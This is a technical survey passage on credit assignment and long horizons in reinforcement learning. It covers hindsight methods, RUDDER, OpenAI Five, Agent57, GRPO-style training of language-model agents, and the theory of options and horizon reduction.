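
Meulemans and colleagues simplified key-to-door to a one-dimensional track with 100 steps between the key and the door. When they supplied exact values of w, COCOA solved the task almost immediately, as quickly as a method with perfect action values. State-based hindsight credit did barely better than REINFORCE, even with exact probabilities. When all the methods had to learn their models, COCOA needed less experience than the others. As the researchers lengthened the track, COCOA kept collecting about the same share of the final rewards, while every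 other method collected a smaller share.

This works best if the agent can tell the important reward from the others. Suppose each episode of the example also contains ten apples, each worth the same as the reward at the door. The agent then earns an average of 10.9 such rewards if it takes the key and 10.26 under its usual policy, so w falls from 2.46 to 0.06, and the network has to learn a much smaller difference. When Meulemans and colleagues gave one of the distracting rewards the same value as the final one, the version that conditions on the reward did noticeably worse, while the version with learned features still did well. Continuous rewards cause the opposite problem. If every state has its own reward value, the reward identifies the state, and the apples add noise again.

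### Noise in immediate rewards

Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, found another weakness in COCOA. The method applies hindsight only to later rewards and credits the immediate reward entirely to the action just taken. If that reward is random, each update contains noise that hindsight could have removed. The problem was largely hidden in key-to-door, because picking up the key brings no noisy reward.

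The demonstration used a 50-step task in which only the first action matters. The right choice depends on a signal the agent sees from the start. It gives a reward of 0.02 at the end, while the wrong choice gives −0.02. Every step before the end gives a random reward of −0.08 or 0.12. By the earlier formula, a plain comparison of returns would need about 2,500 episodes for each action under each of the two signals, or 10,000 episodes in total. That would take all 500,000 steps of the experiment. Even with a perfect hindsight model, COCOA learned much more slowly than the corrected method, Reward Hindsight Credit Assignment (R-HCA).

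R-HCA applies the hindsight ratio to immediate rewards as well. Ramesh and colleagues proved that, with a perfect model, its updates never have a higher variance than COCOA's in one-step problems or in tasks that give a reward only at the end. In a one-step test with two equally likely actions and very noisy rewards, the variance was 0.11 for R-HCA and 5.99 for COCOA. They also constructed a task outside these two classes in which COCOA has the lower variance.

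They then had the agents learn their hindsight models and varied the delay and the noise separately. The agent moves a paddle to catch a fruit that takes 39 steps to fall, but the paddle freezes after a set number of steps. Each step before the last also gives a random positive or negative reward. When the paddle froze after 4 steps and these rewards were ±1.5, R-HCA did well and a standard actor-critic method, which trains a policy together with a value function, failed almost completely. When the rewards were ±0.5, and so had one-ninth the variance, the actor-critic method did best at almost every freezing time, so a long delay alone was not enough to make hindsight worthwhile.

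### Results on larger tasks

RUDDER has been tested the most broadly outside the diagnostic tasks. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added it to PPO in 52 Atari games and trained each agent three times per game, for 200 million frames each time. RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 games, and plain PPO did in the other 23. The gains were large in the four games that the researchers had selected because the rewards were delayed.

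| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Skiing | −29,977 | −29,978 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |

The last three games in the table were not part of that selection. Skiing also has a long delay, but RUDDER made no difference there. Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the LSTM, which assigned rewards to irrelevant events in Hero, for example. They also split episodes into stretches of about 500 steps to save computation, so a reward that arrives later than that can affect the early action's credit only through an ordinary value estimate. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the first reward is very hard to find, both agents scored 0. None of these methods can credit an action until the agent has found the reward that depends on it.

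In Skiing, Raposo and colleagues' agent with synthetic returns reached human-level performance in 25 times fewer steps than Agent57, the previous best agent, while IMPALA without synthetic returns failed to learn. However, they plotted only the four best runs of each agent, so the result shows that the method can work but not how reliably. Tests of Temporal Value Transport outside long-delay tasks mainly checked whether it harmed performance. On tasks that suit ordinary discounted learning, an agent using it generally performed about as well as the same agent without it, and slightly worse on one task.

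The hindsight methods have less experimental evidence behind them. Meulemans and colleagues tested their method in small, purpose-built environments and expected the hindsight model to be harder to learn in complex ones, especially with sparse rewards. The model can learn only from data collected by the current policy. When it conditions on rewards, it can learn only from the steps that earn one.

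Ramesh and colleagues also tried two standard control problems that give frequent feedback. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, R-HCA and COCOA came close to the best possible score, but the actor-critic method learned slightly faster. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, all the hindsight methods were far behind. Rewards there depend on speed, tilt and leg contact together, and the researchers suspect that the hindsight model could not match rewards to the actions that produced them. They propose using hindsight only at steps where it is likely to help and TD learning for the rest.

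## Large training runs that use a single policy without hierarchy

The main evidence that hierarchy is unnecessary comes from single-policy agents trained at very large scale. Some have learned tasks with thousands of steps using standard algorithms, without the special credit assignment methods described above. The strength of this evidence depends on what else helped them, such as frequent rewards, enormous amounts of experience or a model that could already do part of the task.

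### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames per second. OpenAI Five, the system OpenAI trained to play it, chooses an action every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times per game, compared with about 80 moves in a typical game of chess.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes one recurrent network with about 159 million parameters, trained with PPO. Five copies of it control the five characters. Hand-written scripts control a few choices, such as the order in which characters buy items, but no higher-level policy sets goals for the network.

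In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. All games used a restricted version of Dota 2 with 17 of its 117 characters.

In an earlier training run, OpenAI raised the discount factor from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. Each step lasts 0.133 seconds, so the time it takes for a future reward's weight to halve rose from about 46 seconds to about five minutes.

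| γ | Effective horizon in steps | Effective horizon in minutes | Time until a reward loses half its weight | Weight of a reward 20,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 500 | 1.1 | 46 seconds | effectively zero |
| 0.9997 | 3,333 | 7.4 | 5 minutes | 0.25% |

Even at the higher value, winning the game had almost no direct weight in the opening minutes. The agent also earned rewards throughout the game for events such as collecting resources, and Berner and colleagues report that these rewards were important for successful training. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding subgoals, but these rewards meant that the agent rarely had to wait 20,000 steps for feedback.

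To test the effect of the horizon, they continued training an agent that already played well, using different discount factors. Longer horizons produced stronger agents, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes (about 2,700 to 5,400 steps). The agent could therefore benefit from considering rewards thousands of steps away. Because it also received many rewards in between, the experiment does not show that it could link one early action to a single reward thousands of steps later.

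The result is more surprising because credit over several minutes depended on bootstrapping, which worked poorly in Park and colleagues' combination lock. In the learning targets, the weight of directly observed rewards fell by about 5% per step, on top of the discounting. They had lost most of their weight after 20 steps, or less than three seconds, so information about later rewards came mainly from the value network. Frequent rewards probably helped, as did the similarity between game situations, which lets a network apply what it learns in one situation to another. Each update also used up to about 3 million steps, as many as in 150 full games, which averages out much of the noise. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months.

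### Agent57

Agent57 is DeepMind's agent for a standard set of 57 Atari games. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) designed it for games that had defeated earlier agents, including Skiing. The player skis downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds a five-second penalty. The game gives its reward only at the end, based on the total time, so the agent gets no immediate signal that missing a gate was a mistake.

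Agent57 learns 32 policies at once, each with its own discount factor between 0.99 and 0.9999 and its own weight on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. A penalty that arrives 1,000 steps after a mistake keeps 90% of its weight at γ = 0.9999 and almost none at γ = 0.99.

A bandit algorithm, which treats the choice of policy as a one-step problem, selects one of the 32 policies at the start of each episode. During training it picks at random half the time. Otherwise it favours policies with high average scores over the last 160 episodes, adding a bonus for those it has rarely tried. The scores are undiscounted, so the algorithm compares discount factors by total episode score. DeepMind calls this component a meta-controller, but Agent57 is still a flat agent because the selected policy chooses every action in the episode.

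Skiing appears to have mainly required a high discount factor. In a summary of the experiments, Sherwin Chen notes that R2D2, the older agent on which Agent57 builds, also beat the human baseline in Skiing with γ = 0.9999. Using that value in every game made training unstable, so it helps to choose the discount factor separately for each game. For Solaris, another game with long delays, the researchers improved credit assignment by doubling the number of steps over which they trained the network's memory.

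Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human baseline in all 57 games, but it needed far more experience than a person does. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) uses Agent57's scores after 90 billion frames for comparison, which is about 48 years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. In Bowling, where rewards are delayed, Agent57 scored 34 after 1 billion frames and 240 after 90 billion. MEME, a later non-hierarchical agent, scored 262 after 200 million frames, while PPO with RUDDER scored 192 after the same number.

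Better general training can therefore sometimes achieve as much as a specialized credit-assignment method. But specialized methods can still learn from much less experience, as synthetic returns did in Skiing.

### Language models trained on outcome rewards

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on large amounts of text, then often use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics or programming problems. The outcome reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each token can be treated as an action. When the model works as an agent, its attempt consists of turns. In each turn, it writes a message, usually calls a tool such as a search engine, and receives the reply.

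*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys credit assignment for these models. An easy school mathematics problem takes about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, averages about 23,000 on problems from a difficult competition. Agents often take from 10 to more than 100 turns and use from 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. In one software engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

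Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, ignores the order of events within an attempt. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and attempt i with reward Rᵢ receives the score

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group)

Every token the model wrote in that attempt receives the same credit, Aᵢ. If two of eight attempts succeed, each token in the successful attempts gets +1.73 and each token in the failed ones gets −0.58. Training then makes tokens with positive credit more likely and tokens with negative credit less likely. As Zhang points out, one wrong tool call in the third turn causes dozens of correct later actions to receive the same penalty.

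This can still work because actions that don't affect success appear in both successful and failed attempts, so their credit tends to cancel over many groups. GRPO also has no value network, so bootstrapping errors cannot build up. The total reward is between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25, however long the attempt is. By the same calculation as for the key-to-door task, detecting that an action raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% takes about 200 attempts with the action and 200 without. If the action adds only one percentage point, it takes 20,000 of each. Longer tasks are harder to learn mainly because each action tends to have a smaller effect on the outcome.

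### How much one outcome reveals

A success-or-failure signal carries at most one bit of information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt is

−p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

This equals one bit when success and failure are equally likely, and much less when one of them is rare. If exactly one of 64 turns decides the outcome, and each turn is equally likely to be that one, identifying it requires log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Even a perfectly designed series of experiments therefore needs at least the number of attempts in the third column.

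| Chance of success | Information per attempt | Attempts needed to identify one turn in 64 | Chance that all eight attempts in a group fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 6 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 13 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 75 | 92% |

These are lower limits, and GRPO's attempts are not designed to isolate particular turns. If all attempts in a group fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them. Training on outcomes therefore requires a model that already succeeds fairly often, which its earlier training on text makes possible. An agent that started with random actions would hardly ever complete a 64-turn programming task.

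The limit applies only to the reward. A 131,000-token record contains far more information, such as error messages and test results, which newer methods use to assign different credit to different turns.

### Rewarding progress, and the cost of discounting

After every turn, *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reruns the checks that determine whether the agent has finished, and rewards any increase in the share that pass. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to move a wake-up alarm and switch off two others, which gives three checks. GRPO treats an agent that moves the alarm but switches off only one of the others like an agent that did nothing, because both failed.

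Each turn's credit has two parts. One compares the attempt's total score with those of other attempts, as in GRPO. The other depends on the rewards from that turn onwards. A completed task always scores higher than an unfinished one, so the agent can't gain by collecting partial progress instead of finishing.

The researchers trained three sizes of the language model Qwen3.5 on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Each attempt could last up to 50 turns. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

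| Method | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| GRPO with final progress added to the score | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| ProCredit, γ = 1 | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |

Adding final progress to the score helped little, so most of the gain came from crediting progress to the turn that produced it. The advantage was smaller for the largest model, where RLOO, another outcome-only method, reached 78.5%. Ma and colleagues suggest that larger models fail less often, so there is less missing information to recover.

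The last row shows the drawback of discounting by turn. At γ = 0.95, each added turn reduces the credit that earlier turns receive for later rewards by 5%. If the only reward comes at the end, the first turn's credit is 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38 in a 20-turn solution and 0.95³⁹ ≈ 0.14 in a 40-turn solution. The reduction is the same whether the extra turns were wasted or necessary.

When every attempt in a group succeeded, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of cases, so the model learned to take fewer turns. On hard tasks, the 9-billion-parameter version took an average of 24 turns instead of 31, and its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8%.

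In Li and colleagues' robot tasks, by contrast, discounting improved PPO's performance by making the returns less noisy. The result here is not a general argument against discounting, because at γ = 0.95 the effective horizon is only 20 turns, fewer than many of these tasks require. The discount also applied only to the second part of the credit, so the two parts rewarded slightly different goals.

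### Comparing attempts at the same step

When progress checks are unavailable, another approach is to compare what happened after several attempts reached the same situation. GiGPO (2025) groups turns with identical observations and gives more credit to those that led to higher returns. It adds this step-level credit to the whole-attempt credit from GRPO.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, combined such comparisons with hindsight credit. Hindsight Credit Assignment needs the probability of an action given the later outcome, which usually requires a separate model or extra computation. If each action always leads to the same next state and success is the only reward, the ratio simplifies to

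h/π = (chance of success from the next state)/(chance of success from the current state)

The method merges identical states from eight attempts into one graph and estimates the chance of success from each state. It then credits each action by how much the action changes the logarithm of that chance. In the earlier key example, taking the key raises the chance of opening the door from 0.26 to 0.90, the same ratio of 3.46 as before. Failed attempts also help, because they show which states often lead to failure.

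The tests included ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the percentage success rates of two sizes of an older Qwen model after training. HCAPO also uses hindsight credit but estimates the probabilities with an additional run of the language model.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
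|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.1 | 73.4 | 64.1 | 75.4 |
| GiGPO | 89.5 | 93.8 | 74.2 | 82.0 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GraphHCA | 95.7 | 96.9 | 81.3 | 82.4 |

GraphHCA's extra calculations took less than 0.1% of the training time. But these environments suit the method, because the exact same situations recur often and actions have predictable results. In AppWorld, Ma and colleagues could not match situations exactly, so they grouped turns by which checks had passed. With the largest model, GiGPO completed only 57.0% of tasks there, compared with 75.0% for GRPO. Most of this deficit came from GiGPO's default discount factor of 0.95, and with γ = 1 it completed 74.4%.

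Results from different papers are also hard to compare, because details of the training set-up can matter as much as the credit method. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that relies more on step-level credit when the model's response was unusual for that attempt. It reached 96.9% on ALFWorld with the smaller model, while an even mixture of step-level and whole-attempt credit reached 93.1%. But whole-attempt credit alone reached 85.9% in the same set-up, 13 points above the GRPO result that the paper quotes from earlier work. The set-up included up to 300 updates and selection of the best saved version of the model.

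### Returning to an earlier step

Training can also create comparisons deliberately. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ask the model to find the first mistake in a failed attempt. It then returns to just before that step and writes several new continuations. These share the same beginning, so differences in their results must come from what follows. The update changes only the probabilities of the new tokens.

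The method's gains depend on where it returns. On programming problems, it learned two to three times faster than GRPO and reached a higher success rate, while returning to random steps only matched GRPO. About half of the model's choices were at or before the first real mistake, judged by comparison with the choices of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. From these points, at least one of four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% from points after the mistake.

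Their theory explains why random resets are inefficient. If only a share p of the visited states offers a substantially better action, sampling just those states multiplies the data needed for one policy update by p², a hundredfold reduction when p is 10%. This assumes that such states can be identified perfectly, but the model often misidentifies where it went wrong.

Samanta and colleagues did not test the method on agents that use tools over many turns. Returning to an earlier step in a written solution only requires deleting the later text, but an agent may have changed files or sent messages since that step. Zhang warns that restoring the text does not restore the environment. If the environment is not restored, a comparison may credit the wrong action.

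### Letting the model identify important turns

On long tasks, the record of earlier turns can outgrow the amount of text a model can process, and the model then has to replace it with a summary. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to cite the turns that provided important evidence whenever it writes a summary. In a successful attempt, a cited turn receives additional credit unless failed attempts also cite a similar one. Turns cited repeatedly in failed attempts but never in successful ones receive a larger penalty.

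They tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult questions that require many searches. A model with 32 billion parameters answered 47.0% correctly, compared with 33.3% after training with GRPO. A method that used summaries but gave all turns the same credit reached 36.9%, so about 10 of the 14 points of improvement may come from credit assignment and the rest from the summaries. When the researchers replaced the model's citations with random ones, accuracy fell to 38.6%, which suggests that the model identified useful turns. The test set contained only 83 questions, so each question changes the score of a single run by 1.2 points.

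### How long a task agents can complete

Researchers usually measure the length of an agent's tasks in human working time instead of steps. They estimate how long each task takes a skilled person and find the length at which the agent succeeds at a fixed rate, often 50%. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) reports that this length has grown roughly exponentially over recent generations of models. As of late 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

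This growth does not measure credit assignment, because anything that reduces errors lengthens the tasks an agent can complete. If errors occur independently and a single error ruins a task, an agent needs 99.3% reliability per step to succeed half the time over 100 steps, and 99.93% over 1,000. A larger model, better training data or a different reward can each reduce errors, and developers usually change several of these at once between generations.

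The software that runs the model's tools, stores information and retries failed steps also changes, and the same model can complete longer tasks with better software. If the software starts sub-agents, the complete system is no longer a flat agent. Human working time is also an imperfect guide to the number of decisions, since a task that takes a person a day may take a model few steps. A fair test of flat training would change only the training method and keep the model, software and tasks the same.

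## How multi-step actions shorten the horizon in theory, and what they cost

An agent needs fewer decisions to complete a long task if each decision starts a behaviour that runs for many steps, such as "pick up the key" or "walk to the door and open it" in the corridor. Most theoretical work on such behaviours uses the options framework from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). The theory shows that options can sharply reduce the number of decisions and updates, but most of its results assume that the agent already has good options.

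### The options framework

An option consists of a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy that chooses actions while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, the agent can start the option "walk to the door and open it" anywhere in the corridor if it holds the key. Under the option's policy, the agent steps right until it reaches the door and then opens it, which ends the option. An elementary action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so the agent can choose among elementary actions and longer options. The higher-level policy that makes these choices is called the controller.

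The state in which an option stops, the reward it collects and the time it takes depend only on the option and the state in which it starts. Sutton and colleagues concluded that a Markov decision process with any fixed set of options forms a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), in which each choice may last a variable number of steps. The best values the agent can achieve with these options satisfy

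v(s) = maxₒ E[R + γᵏv(s′)]

where k is the number of steps that option o lasts, R is the discounted reward it collects and s′ is the state in which it stops. Value iteration and Q-learning still converge when they use this equation. The options have to stay fixed, however. If the agent is still learning them, the controller's problem keeps changing.

With the two options for the corridor, the reward affects the value estimate at the key after one success instead of about 500, because the outcome of walking to the door updates that estimate directly. However, the target is noisier, as with an n-step return.

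Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the effect on planning in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where each move went in the intended direction two thirds of the time. They defined eight options, each of which took the agent from anywhere in one room to one of that room's two hallways. When the goal was in a hallway, value iteration with these options found an optimal policy in two passes, while two passes with single moves gave accurate values only within two cells of the goal.

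When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not solve the task because they only stop in hallways. With both options and elementary actions, accurate values spread cell by cell to the nearest hallway and then room by room, and the estimates were close to correct everywhere after four passes. In both cases, the planner started with the options and an accurate model of where each one leads.

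### Discounting over a whole option

The factor γᵏ shortens the horizon. At γ = 0.99, a ten-step option multiplies the value of the state where it ends by 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. If every option lasts ten steps, the effective horizon is 1/(1−0.904), or about 10 decisions, compared with 100 for single-step actions.

The same substitution works in the classical error bound. If every option lasts at least k steps, γᵏ replaces γ throughout the derivation. Compared with the best policy that uses only these options, the agent's loss is therefore at most

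2γᵏε/(1−γᵏ)²

| Steps per option | Horizon in decisions, γ = 0.99 | Multiplier of ε, γ = 0.99 | Horizon in decisions, γ = 0.999 | Multiplier of ε, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 19,800 | 1,000 | 1,998,000 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 198 | 100.5 | 19,980 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 200 |

Ten-step options reduce the multiplier a hundredfold. They also make a higher γ practical, because the multiplier for ten-step options at γ = 0.999 is about the same as for elementary actions at γ = 0.99.

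These figures hold only if the error per iteration, ε, stays the same, but predicting the result of ten steps is usually harder than predicting the result of one. If the agent predicts an option's outcome by chaining ten one-step predictions, each off by up to ε, the errors can add up to 9.6ε, which raises the multiplier from 198 to about 1,890. Scherrer and Lesner achieved a similar multiplier, 2,071, without options by cycling through the last ten policies. Options lose their whole advantage in the bound only if they make the error about 100 times larger.

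A published bound for options is more cautious. Mann, Mannor and Precup (2015), in *Approximate Value Iteration with Temporally Extended Actions*, extended the bounds based on average error. In the simplest case, their multiplier is

2γᵈC/(1−γ)²

where d is the shortest expected duration of any option and C, as in Munos's work, accounts for the agent reaching states that were rare in training. The options change the numerator but not the denominator. For ten-step options at γ = 0.99, the multiplier before including C is 18,088, only 9% lower than with elementary actions.

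Part of the improvement appears instead in C, which counts only the states where options end. If every option lasts ten steps and the agent's visits match the training data, C falls from 1 to about 0.1, and the full multiplier is about 1,800. Mann and colleagues note that values computed with options may be harder to fit than those computed with elementary actions, which would increase the error being multiplied.

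### Discounting once per option

Making fewer decisions does not give a late reward more weight. At γ = 0.99, the reward at the door has a weight of only 0.0066 when the agent is at the key, because the walk still takes 500 steps. The factor γᵏ preserves the original objective, so distant rewards still get little weight.

In 2019, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed discounting per option rather than per step. If each completed option reduces the weight of later rewards by 1%, however long it lasts, the reward at the door has a weight of 0.99 when the agent starts to pick up the key. With ten-step options, an effective horizon of 100 decisions covers 1,000 steps.

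Discounting once per completed option, rather than once per time step, changes the agent's goal. The agent no longer has a reason to prefer a fast option to a slow one. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would even prefer one slow option to ten fast ones that earn the same final reward, because the nine extra decisions multiply the reward's weight by 0.91. The designer therefore has to choose options whose lengths suit the task, or add a separate penalty for time.

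### Keeping elementary actions available

A designer who is unsure about the options can let the agent use elementary actions as well. The agent can then represent every policy it could before, but the worst-case guarantee no longer improves, because an elementary action discounts the next value only by γ and the bound must cover an agent that always chooses elementary actions. In the corridor, such an agent could still step left and right forever. Mann and colleagues' multiplier returns to 2γC/(1−γ)², or 19,800 when γ = 0.99 and C = 1.

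Options can still speed up convergence if the value estimates start too low. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and the only reward, worth 1, comes at the end of a ten-step option. In the first pass of value iteration, the option appears to be worth 0.91 and every elementary action 0, so the agent immediately gets an accurate value. If there is instead no reward and every estimate starts at 1, the option appears to be worth 0.904 and an elementary action 0.99. Value iteration keeps the larger figure, so the error shrinks by only 1% per pass, as it would without options.

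*Scaling Up Approximate Value Iteration with Options* (Mann and Mannor, 2014) showed that options can speed up convergence from such pessimistic estimates even if they are suboptimal and available in only a few places. In the later analysis by Mann and colleagues, the speed depends on how long the options last and how quickly the agent can reach a state that offers one. At γ = 0.99, reducing the influence of the starting estimates to a tenth takes 229 iterations with elementary actions. It takes 23 if a near-optimal ten-step option is available in every state, and 85 if the agent may need up to four decisions to reach a state that offers one. These figures hold only if the estimates stay below the true values throughout, and approximation errors can push them above.

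If the options that speed up convergence fall short of the best choice by α, the bound also includes an additional error of α per iteration, multiplied by the same factor as any other error.

Fewer iterations do not necessarily mean less computation. Simulating a ten-step option usually takes ten times as long as simulating one action, so 23 iterations with options may need about as much simulation as 229 without them. The saving is largest when fitting the value function takes most of the time, because the agent then fits it 23 times instead of 229.

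### Learning faster but losing some policies

When the agent has to explore, options change both how fast it learns and how good its final policy can be. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, measured both effects by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with always following the best policy. After n decisions that take T steps in total,

regret = regret compared with the best policy over options + T(ρ\* − ρₒ\*)

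where ρ\* is the highest possible average reward per step and ρₒ\* is the highest that the agent can achieve with its options.

The first term is the reward lost while the agent learns to use the options. The second is the reward it keeps losing after that, because even the best combination of options earns less than the best policy. If the best policy earns 0.10 per step and the best combination of options earns 0.09, the second term reaches 10,000 units of reward over a million steps. The first term grows more slowly, roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so any gap between the two averages eventually dominates. Adding elementary actions closes the gap but gives the agent more choices to explore. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition to argue for a wider range of options, which its controller creates by mixing several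 reward functions.

The benefit is also limited because the regret bound grows with the square root of the number of decisions. If options last ten steps on average and nothing else changes, the agent makes a tenth as many decisions, but the bound shrinks only by a factor of about 3.2. Options can also make it harder to move between states. This can raise the bound, which grows with the environment's diameter, the longest expected travel time between any two states when the agent takes the fastest route.

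Fruit and Lazaric illustrated the tradeoff on a square grid. The agent earns a reward at a target cell and then restarts at a random cell. Each of its four options moves it in one direction and is equally likely to stop after any number of cells from 1 to m. In a 100 × 100 grid, the regret bound with options is lowest at m = 7, where it is 36% below the bound for elementary actions. From m = 21, it exceeds that bound because the agent too often overshoots the cells it needs to reach. In simulations too, longer options first reduced the regret and then raised it above the level for elementary actions.

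The advantage disappears if each option must move the agent exactly m cells. The agent can still achieve the best average reward, but it may be unable to reach a neighbouring cell without passing through the target and restarting elsewhere. The diameter grows by a factor of up to 1+m², and no value of m satisfies Fruit and Lazaric's condition for an improvement. Options that can stop early are therefore much safer for exploration, even when the best policy never needs to stop them early.

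In this example, the number of states and the number of choices in each state stay the same. The benefit comes from more efficient exploration, because the agent travels in straight lines instead of wandering. The comparison assumes that every option has a maximum duration. For options that can run indefinitely, the bound has an extra logarithmic factor and is eventually worse than the one for elementary actions. Fruit and Lazaric left open whether this is a weakness of options or only of the proof.

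### Repeated subproblems

Options alone leave the number of states unchanged. According to *Value Iteration with Options and State Aggregation* (Ciosek and Silver, 2015), options give their full benefit in planning only when the planner also groups states together. Many large problems also contain the same small problem several times, which *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) identifies as a related source of savings. Its example is a robot that collects rubbish in a building where many rooms have the same layout, so what the robot learns in one room applies to every room of that type.

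Their agent knows in advance how the states divide into subproblems and which subproblems are equivalent. Before each episode, it draws a plausible model of the environment from its current beliefs and plans with it. If it plans perfectly, its expected regret over T episodes grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

H^(3/2) M√(KAT)

where H is the episode length, A is the number of actions, M is the number of states in the largest subproblem, including its exits, and K is the number of different types of subproblem. The corresponding bound for a flat agent has the total number of states, S, in place of M√K.

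Suppose a building has 2,000 states in 100 rooms, M is 25 and there are four types of room. M√K is then 50, so the bound is 40 times lower than the flat one. If all 100 rooms were different, M√K would be 250 and the bound would still be eight times lower, because the agent knows that each action can lead only to the same room or its exits. Hierarchy lowers the bound by reducing the number of unknown probabilities to learn, but the horizon factor, H^(3/2), is the same with and without it.

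Planning can also take less computation. The planner solves each type of room several times, with different assumed values for its exits, and uses the solutions as options in a smaller problem that contains only the exits. Wen and colleagues' formulas give a 64-fold reduction in computation for the example, which has four actions, 200 exits in total and five sets of assumed values. But if none of the assumed values leads to the right behaviour in a room, the planner can miss the best overall policy. The resulting loss recurs in every episode, like the permanent term in Fruit and Lazaric's decomposition.

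### Freezing slow state variables

Some problems have no obvious subgoals, but parts of their state change much more slowly than others. In a warehouse, for example, stock levels can change sharply from day to day while demand changes gradually. Wang and Jiang (2025), in *Faster Reinforcement Learning by Freezing Slow States*, used this difference to build a two-level planner.

The method first divides time into blocks of T steps, so that the discount factor between blocks is γᵀ. This step alone does not worsen the solution, but it does not reduce computation either, because the planner now has to choose a complete T-step policy for each block instead of a single action. To simplify the choice, the method calculates a policy for the last T−1 steps in advance, as if the slow variables did not change and nothing after the block mattered. The upper level then uses the true dynamics but chooses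 only the first action of each block.

With γ = 0.995 and T = 6, the discount factor per block is 0.970, and the effective horizon falls from 200 steps to about 34 blocks, so value iteration at the upper level converges in far fewer passes. However, freezing the variables and ignoring later blocks both cause errors that extra computation cannot remove. Even with the shorter horizon, the bound multiplies the resulting error in a block's reward by about 2,300.

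The best T therefore depends on how much computation is available. In a numerical example based on their bounds, Wang and Jiang found that T = 16 was best for a small budget, T = 9 for a medium one, and ordinary value iteration for a large one.

Their experiments also used γ = 0.995. In an inventory problem with 561 states, T = 6 gave nearly optimal results with much less computation than ordinary value iteration. T = 12 improved faster at first but levelled off lower. A planner that ignored demand altogether performed poorly. In a delivery task on an 11 × 11 grid, T = 3 never performed well, probably because three steps were too few to plan a useful part of a delivery. The ordinary methods needed nearly three times as much computation as T = 6 to reach 75% of the optimal return. These are small problems with separable slow variables, so the results may not apply to tasks in which one early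 action permanently changes a slow variable, as picking up the key does.

### Short segments can hide the decisive action

All these methods assume that the agent can connect events in one part of a task to events in the next. Without that connection, a shorter horizon can make the right policy impossible to find. Nidadala and Guthi (2026) proved this in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* for agents that learn from short segments of recorded episodes and cannot collect new data.

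In the first example, the agent chooses between L and R at the start, then passes through a fixed chain of states with no further choices. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 for L and 0 for R. Suppose the episode lasts 12 steps and the learner trains on ten-step segments that begin just after the choice. Every segment then contains the same ten moves and no reward, whether the agent chose L or R.

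| Part of the episode | After L | After R | In the training segments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | choose L | choose R | no |
| Steps 2 to 11 | same ten moves, reward 0 | same ten moves, reward 0 | yes |
| Step 12 | reward 1 | reward 0 | no |

A policy that always chooses L and a policy that always chooses R have returns of 1 and 0, but they produce identical training data. No algorithm trained only on these segments can determine which policy is better, even with more episodes, a larger network or more training. Nidadala and Guthi call a problem and its data set "H-sufficient" if policies that produce the same distribution of segments of length H always have the same return, which is not true in this example.

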